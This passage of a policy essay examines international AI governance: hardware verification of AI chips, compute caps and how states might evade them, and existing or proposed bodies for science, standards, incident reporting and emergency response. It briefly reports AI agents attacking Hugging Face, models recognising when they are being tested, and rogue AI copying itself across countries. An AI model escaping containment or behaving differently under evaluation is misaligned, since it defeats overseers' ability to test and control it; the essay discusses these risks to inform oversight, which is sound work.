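In his 2024 paper, Bengio wrote that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, and that states might not sign without one. He suggested building checks into the hardware and cited *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), a report hosted on his own website. Its design, FlexHEG, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second, smaller processor that can read everything going in and out of the chip.

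The second processor could record how many operations went into a model and how many chips worked together. It would sign a summary, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations", without revealing the model or its training data. It could also block actions such as a large training run without a valid licence or the export of unencrypted model weights. If someone tried to open the box, the processor would erase the secret key it signs with, and it could destroy the AI chip as well.

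Whoever sets the rules for these processors would have great power. The 2024 report proposes that the processors accept new rules only if a fixed number of parties have signed them, such as five of seven governments. Chips might also stop working unless their owners installed an update about every three months. Owners could always go back to a basic set of rules that limits only how many chips can work together, so that the signatories could not impose ever harsher ones. Owners could also review everything the processors send out.

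This protects small users better than large ones. If an update needs signatures from five of seven governments, any three can refuse to sign and leave every country with only small groups of chips. A version that keeps records but can't block anything avoids this danger and is probably the only one a great power would accept at first.

The plan is conceivable because few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. However, a country that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by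 making them without the box. China has been building its own chip industry, partly to escape American export controls.

Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for sabotage. If a manufacturer had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 sabotaged devices and 1% with ten. The test is therefore good at catching secret training, which takes thousands of chips, but poor at preventing the theft of a model, which may take only one sabotaged device.

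### Prototypes, costs and dates

The 2024 report described a prototype that its designers were building from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of that cost being the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called such devices conceptual and recommended working on simpler chip licences alongside them.

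*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI. Redesigning the chips would take one to four years of that, and the old ones would become obsolete over the rest. If engineers could easily add the feature to existing chips, deployment might take two to four years.

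The research looks cheap. The estimates for the processor and its software total 50 to 80 person-years of work, or $15 million to $24 million at $300,000 per person-year. That is about a tenth of what Canada and Germany have offered LawZero, but this figure excludes the tamper-proof box and all manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances and 5% if regulations required it.

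By August 2026, engineers were testing parts of such systems on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which intercepts data moving through a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computation to check it. A start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's published failures may be more useful evidence than Amodo's account, because Amodo sells this kind of hardware and has a reason to sound optimistic. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the electric current an H200 draws, which might reveal training disguised as ordinary service to customers.

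None of these methods is ready for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade checks on or near the chips until there is much more research. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews nearly ready, but can't say how well these would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues compare approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, which they say vary in maturity.

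### A treaty that caps training computation

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the number that outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4. At a declared data centre, an inspector would see chips with the right serial numbers, unbroken seals, power readings and a signed total for each training run. A company that trained a model with three times the permitted operations and reported the work as customer service would run a serious risk of being caught, because the computations inspectors reran, the network traffic and the power readings would all have to match its report.

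Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a hidden data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. One with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 fit in a shipping container. They also compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, a cheat would exceed each cap after the following times.

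| Hidden chips | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually, unless the owner disguises it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Very probably |

The treaties that would do most for safety are the hardest to check. A cap of 10²⁷ computing operations is fairly easy to enforce, because breaking it within a year takes a site that is very hard to hide. A cap of 10²⁴ would prevent much more, but a violator willing to wait could break it with a container of chips.

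A cheat could also split the training across several sites. Ten containers with 100 chips each could together pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month if the connections between them were fast enough, and researchers are finding ways to train with slower connections. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on a huge number of home computers, so the main danger is medium-sized sites.

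Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after two years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could do what had once taken 9 × 10²⁵. To forbid the same abilities, the treaty would have to lower its cap to about 10²⁴, and a cheat would then need about 1,100 chips instead of 10,000 to exceed it in a month. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help those with the most chips, who will stay ahead and can build defences. But a cap stops law-abiding developers from using their extra chips to stay ahead, so this reply holds only if the treaty exempts some of them, such as Bengio's laboratories.

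Inspectors would also need to account for chips that companies bought before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that further work could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small, honest companies around the world. A single site with all million chips would be impossible to hide because it would use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Smaller sites would be easier to hide, and a tenth of the chips would be enough for a hundred sites with 1,000 each. A census when the treaty began would help, though Aarne and Petrie admit that it could hardly prove that no government had a secret data centre.

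Finally, a cap on training does not cover what people do with a trained model. An inspector adding up training computation would have noticed nothing wrong during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether the checks will be ready in time

If chip designers began work in January 2027, chips with built-in checks would dominate frontier AI between late 2030 and late 2034. Bengio's 2023 range for the arrival of superhuman AI begins in 2028, before those chips would be that common. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking for better tools (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune (2026)).

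But checks don't have to be perfect to be useful. In the game with a shared danger, a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, −2 if d (the loss that everyone suffers if anyone races) is 2. If it discovers the cheating early enough to start racing too, it gets −1 instead. Let q be the probability that checks reveal the cheating in time, and p, as before, the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then pays when

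p × (d − 1) > (1 − p) × (1 − q).

When d is 2, p must be above one half without checks, above one third if checks work half the time, and above about 9% if they work 90% of the time. This supports the argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust.

By the same formula, even perfect checks won't persuade a government that puts d below 1. Checks that discover cheating a year later are also useless if a lead of a few months would be decisive, because q is still zero.

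Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that better checks can create new obstacles, because information that reassures a rival may also reveal secrets to it. In the 1963 dispute over underground nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to distinguish tests from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, and neither came from seismologists.

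Daley describes a more modest bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would announce very large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, without limiting their size. This seems a sensible place to start, because the largest runs are the easiest to detect and a government gives up little by announcing a run that its rival's satellites and spies would probably find anyway. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden data centres, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". A clean report on the declared sites could then falsely reassure governments and make them less watchful.

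The research also needs funding. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, two of FlexHEG's designers, argue for a publicly backed and open programme, and Bengio told Wiblin that governments should fund such work. Middle powers could do this research without permission from the United States or China, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia provide verification. A humanity defence organisation could install the first devices in its own laboratories and let outsiders try to defeat them. Rivals would then have some evidence of how much computing the coalition was using, but not of what it intended to do with the results.

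## Which parts of the organisation already exist

Most of the tasks in Bengio's plan, including managing seals, chip registers and inspections, need an organisation to run them. Parts of that organisation already exist, and they are easier to identify if we divide its work into five functions: assessing the science, setting standards, collecting incident reports, doing joint safety research, and responding together in an emergency.

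An earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), lists eight functions and groups them under four model institutions. Bengio was a co-author, and he testified to the US Senate the same month.

| Model institution | What it would do | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Help experts agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
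| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computers and models they need for safety work | CERN |

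Ho and colleagues then looked for bodies that already performed the eight functions and found some for only three. The OECD, the G7 and others were building agreement on risks and opportunities, two standards organisations were writing technical standards, and a few countries were restricting chip exports. The paper listed no bodies for the other five functions, which included safety research and checking compliance.

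The list includes neither incident reporting nor emergency response, perhaps because there had been few incidents by 2023. Ho and colleagues mention countermeasures only as one possible use of the Collaborative's AI, which could repair weak points in critical infrastructure and let experts start studying dangerous systems earlier. They warn that AI capable of this might also be exceptionally easy to misuse.

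### Assessing the science

The first function is the furthest along. After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has chaired from the start. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition.

That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had senior advisers who disagree about the danger. They included Hinton; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of catastrophe; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. An update that October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), lists two advisers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, so Chinese scientists have a place in the report that they would not have in a coalition of democracies. The update also names all 14 members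 of the secretariat, nine at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila.

The 2026 edition draws on 100 experts and runs to 220 pages, according to the news site Transformer. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The team added the October update because it thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The latest IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite was written by 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 papers. The AI report is faster partly because its writers decide what goes into it, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

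The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Their remit excludes military AI. A separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets governments, companies and researchers discuss the findings, but neither it nor the panel can make rules. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

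Even so, the panel took 17 months to set up. Governments agreed on the idea in September 2024, settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026. The vote on the members was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The two groups overlap. Every country had a say in creating the UN panel, so a government that distrusts Britain or Bengio may still accept the panel's findings. The Safety Report, however, is quicker and has been running for a few years. Ho and colleagues expected this trade-off, warning that wide representation could make it harder for experts to reach meaningful agreement.

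Neither group can make a company show it an unreleased system. Both have to rely on published research and what companies choose to reveal, which may not include the most worrying developments. For example, OpenAI's agents were using message boards in training for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

### The network of national institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI systems directly. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

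In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names that year. The new name may help keep the United States involved, since its government is more comfortable with measurement than with international oversight. The name also describes the work fairly well, since institutes test the same model, compare their results and try to find out why they differ. The first such exercise, in 2024, used a model from Meta.

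The network does joint safety research on a small scale. At the launch, members and donors promised a little over $11 million, mainly for research on AI-generated content. Canada and Germany have offered LawZero about twenty times as much. The network has no treaty, so members can leave at any time, and companies decide how much access each institute gets.

Ho and colleagues foresaw that a company might refuse to let outsiders study a valuable model in case they copied it, and suggested matching the level of access to the needs of the research. Someone designing a test for dangerous abilities can often work through the same interface as a paying customer. Someone studying how models work inside needs a model's weights, but may not need those of the newest and most sensitive model.

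Their other concern was that a big public project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where the dangerous systems are. Dual appointments might help, with researchers splitting their week between the two. This would be awkward for Bengio's laboratories, because a researcher who knew the network's secret countermeasures would also be working for a company that might one day need to be stopped.

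### Canada's technology stability board

The most developed official proposal for a new body comes from Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September 2026 that a global "technology stability" organisation like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 on 22 September (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before release.

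The Financial Stability Board is an obvious model for Carney, who chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. It has no legal power over its members, which include the United States and China. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital.

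A technology stability board could work in the same way. It would agree on tests and list the models that should be tested, and each country's regulator would bar the sale of a listed model until it passed. The board could start quickly because it would need no inspectors or treaty.

The comparison with banking is limited because most rich countries have large banks and a regulator that knows them well, while nearly all frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. Most members could therefore only restrict sales in their own markets. Ho and colleagues mention a precedent for this in aviation, where states can keep out flights from countries that do not meet ICAO's standards.

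Members of such a board can also ignore their agreements. Banking supervisors from the main economies completed a set of capital rules in December 2017, but American regulators had still not finished applying them eight years later.

Wide membership would slow the board down. The Financial Stability Board decides by consensus. If each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposed test, independently of the others, seven members will all agree about 70% of the time, and twenty about 36% of the time. Starting with the G7 would therefore be faster, but it would leave out China, whose companies make the best models that anyone can download.

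Part of Carney's concern is that countries rely on too few AI suppliers. He compared a shutdown involving Anthropic's AI to the 2008 financial crisis and called for more redundancy and diversity in AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. A board that made members' AI supply more reliable would be useful, but it might do nothing about rogue AI.

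Testing before release has limits too. The 2026 Safety Report warned that it was becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Such testing also comes too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Incident reporting would help with both problems. Solomon's idea of the board had grown to include incident reporting by the end of September, according to Riehl (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

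It is not clear how hard Canada is pushing. In September Solomon did not claim that Canada was leading the talks, and pointed instead to domestic legislation, including rules for chatbots, and the $150 million it was investing in Bengio's work (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). By 3 December the board still did not exist and he sounded more impatient, telling reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

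The Financial Stability Board has itself addressed a risk from frontier AI. Muncaster (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, that the Board had warned G20 banking leaders about cyberattacks using the technology.

### Company promises and government declarations

The United States has instead relied on voluntary commitments by companies. On 29 September 2026 American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their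 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord covers most of the world's leading developers outside China, and it has deadlines, which most of the international proposals lack. However, foreign governments have no vote on the standards, though their citizens share the risk. The auditors will also depend on the companies for their fees. Accounting had the same weakness until the energy company Enron collapsed and the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

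The White House and leading AI companies released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but still sees unanswered questions about governing frontier AI.

AI companies may also set up their own regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is private, but it can fine or expel brokers, and the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. The new authority would be much weaker than FINRA if AI companies could leave whenever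 they disliked a decision.

Governments have issued several declarations. The September statement by Finland, Norway and others called for shared incident reporting (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The Paris Declaration followed in November, and Canada and the Netherlands both published it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone. It gives almost as much weight to spreading AI, and calls for "safe adoption". The Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement, so it depends on its supporters' goodwill.

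Also in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados, called for a framework on AI risk within a year. A year would be quick for the UN, which took 17 months to set up a panel with no power to make rules.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, an agreement there would matter more than another statement by middle powers, but it would probably have to be vague for both to accept it. Disclosure of incidents seems the most promising part, because the two countries have already begun to discuss alerting each other.

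### Recording failures

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter in which they asked for an international body with a narrower task. It would standardise how developers contain AI systems during testing and keep a record of every security incident in which containment failed. Developers would have to report these incidents, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie of the University of Toronto told Riehl that the scientists drafted the letter after talking to people who work on AI and on security.

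Pooling reports would let people notice a problem sooner. Suppose ten companies use the same flawed containment method, and each has a 10% chance per month of an escape. A company that knows only about its own incidents will wait ten months, on average, for its first warning. If all ten share their reports, the average wait is about a month and a half.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas the Australian government waited about three months to hear about the attack on its Medicare portal. But countries outside the EU have no right to see the reports made to the AI Office. The OECD also tracks AI incidents worldwide, but it relies mostly on news coverage,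 so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet.

Companies will report more honestly if their reports do not count against them. Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator will generally not penalise an unintentional mistake if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA can run this system because it does not regulate airlines.

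The same arrangement would suit AI, with one body collecting the reports and national regulators punishing companies that fail to send them. The arrangement is a reason to keep the incident register separate from Canada's board if the board will also decide which models may go on sale. A company that expects an honest report to delay its product will be tempted to describe an escape as a minor fault.

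The signatories' demand that failures be made public would be hard to apply to Bengio's own plan, because his laboratories would be working on very powerful AI in secret and might have some of the most important failures to report. The word "eventually" in the letter allows them to delay publication while they repair a weakness. Someone outside the network would have to decide when the delay ends, because a laboratory with an embarrassing accident would always have a security reason to wait longer.

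### Responding together

Several existing arrangements would apply if a rogue AI escaped. National computer emergency teams have shared warnings through an international association, FIRST, since 1990. An EU network of officials, EU-CyCLONe, coordinates the response to large cyberattacks, and the EU has a reserve of private security companies it can send to help. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the EU market. If there were a biological attack, the International Health Regulations would require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency.

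None of these depends on who or what launched the attack, so people responding to malicious software can start work before they know whether a criminal or an AI wrote it.

But an AI agent might copy itself onto rented computers in twelve countries. Withdrawing the original model from sale would not stop the copies. The emergency teams could tell each other where the copies are, but each government would have to get the computers on its own territory switched off under its own law. If each country has a 90% chance of doing this within a day, the chance that all twelve succeed is only 28%, and one surviving copy could spread again. Defenders would need to agree beforehand on who can order a shutdown, how quickly and on what evidence.

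Oil-importing countries solved a similar problem after the 1973 embargo by setting up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. Its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. When supplies fail, they decide together to release some of the oil, and each contributes a share. They first did so during the Gulf War in 1991. For AI, the equivalent stocks would be spare computers that have never been connected to the internet, clean copies of essential software, and orders to data centres that a minister could sign at once.

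The IEA also shows that such a system needs specific duties and a way for members to check that the others have met them, as they can with oil stocks. Stored oil stays usable, but a countermeasure developed against one year's AI may not work against the next year's, so the laboratories would have to keep renewing the stock.

Companies have proposed a looser version of collective defence. In September 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Amazon and others signed a letter calling for a "surge" against AI-driven hacking that would give more defenders AI that is good at cybersecurity (World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026)). This is close to what Bengio means by defensive AI, and the companies have far more of it than any government laboratory. They can also withdraw it, and some of them make the AI systems that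 defenders might have to stop. The same round-up mentions that members of Britain's House of Lords had called for a government "kill switch" for AI, which would at least give the government control over shutting AI down.

The table sets the main bodies and proposals against the five functions. A dash means that the function is not among the announced tasks.

| Body or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Science | Standards | Incident reports | Joint research | Emergency response |
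|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Exists | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| UN scientific panel | Exists | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Network of national institutes | Exists | Partly | Methods of testing | – | Joint tests | – |
| EU AI Office | Exists, for the EU market | – | Yes | Yes | – | Can order withdrawals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, for companies | – | Yes | – | – | – |
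| Technology stability board | Proposed | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| The scientists' register | Proposed | – | For containment | Yes | – | – |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | – | Principles | Disclosure | – | – |
| Bengio's laboratories | Proposed, with LawZero as a possible start | – | For members | – | Yes | Countermeasures |

Since Ho and colleagues described the situation in 2023, the most progress has been in assessing the science and testing models. Most new proposals concern standards and incidents, probably because governments and companies can easily make commitments on these.

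### A new body or stronger old ones

Ho and colleagues leave open whether new institutions or existing ones should take on the work. The best argument for using existing ones is that they can act faster. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, members of the IAEA agreed within five months on two conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and the other on sending help. The agency already had staff and offices, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The IAEA itself had taken more than three and a half years to set up after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

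An existing body may also be easier for the United States to accept. The country already belongs to the network of institutes, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, and giving one of them a new task would look less like the world government that President Trump objects to. Small countries also have reason to prefer an existing body, because they have too few AI experts to send to five different organisations.

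*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argues for a new international agreement. It says that the UN and the AI summits are doing important work but are probably not on track for the hardest tasks, such as detecting or preventing the development of unacceptably dangerous AI. Countries would first sign a general convention and then add protocols on the most urgent problems.

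This method has had mixed results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer set no limits on harmful chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them just two years later. The climate convention of 1992 followed the same plan, but its first protocol took five years to negotiate and another seven to come into force. The ozone negotiators had a narrower problem and soon had substitutes for the chemicals. AI looks more like climate change in both respects.

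Strengthening an existing body is difficult mainly because its current members have to agree. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, so it is unlikely to support giving that panel powers of inspection. The network of institutes could start collecting incident reports now if its members wanted to, but it would receive none from China, which belongs to neither the network nor the OECD.

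The founders of a new body could choose its members and purpose, but rivals can create new bodies too. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and a Brookings briefing a year later was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If rival bodies each had their own standards and incident registers, companies could choose the easier standards, and registers that did not share reports would each miss some warnings. Ho and colleagues caution that a club of like-minded countries decides more easily at first but may find it harder to attract the others later.

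Some of the best precedents combine new and existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board grew out of a weaker forum founded in 1999. The IEA was new, but its founders placed it within the OECD so that it could start work quickly and its members could take on duties that other OECD members did not share.

Capable teams already do the science and testing. They mainly need more money and better access to unreleased models. An incident register needs as many countries as possible to take part, so it would work best in an organisation that includes both the United States and China, with rules narrow enough for both to accept. A group of willing countries could prepare for emergencies as the IEA's founders did, by taking on specific duties and using an existing organisation's staff and offices.

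It is harder to find an existing organisation that could run the secret laboratories. A UN body would have trouble keeping countermeasures secret from most of its members, and CERN's convention requires it to publish its results. The network of institutes is a closer fit because several of its members already handle classified information, but it depends on companies trusting it with their models, and they might trust it less if it were also building rival ones. Bengio's laboratories would therefore probably need a new treaty among a few states. They could still use the network's tests and report their own failures to the shared register, which would give countries outside the coalition at least one way of knowing when something had gone wrong.
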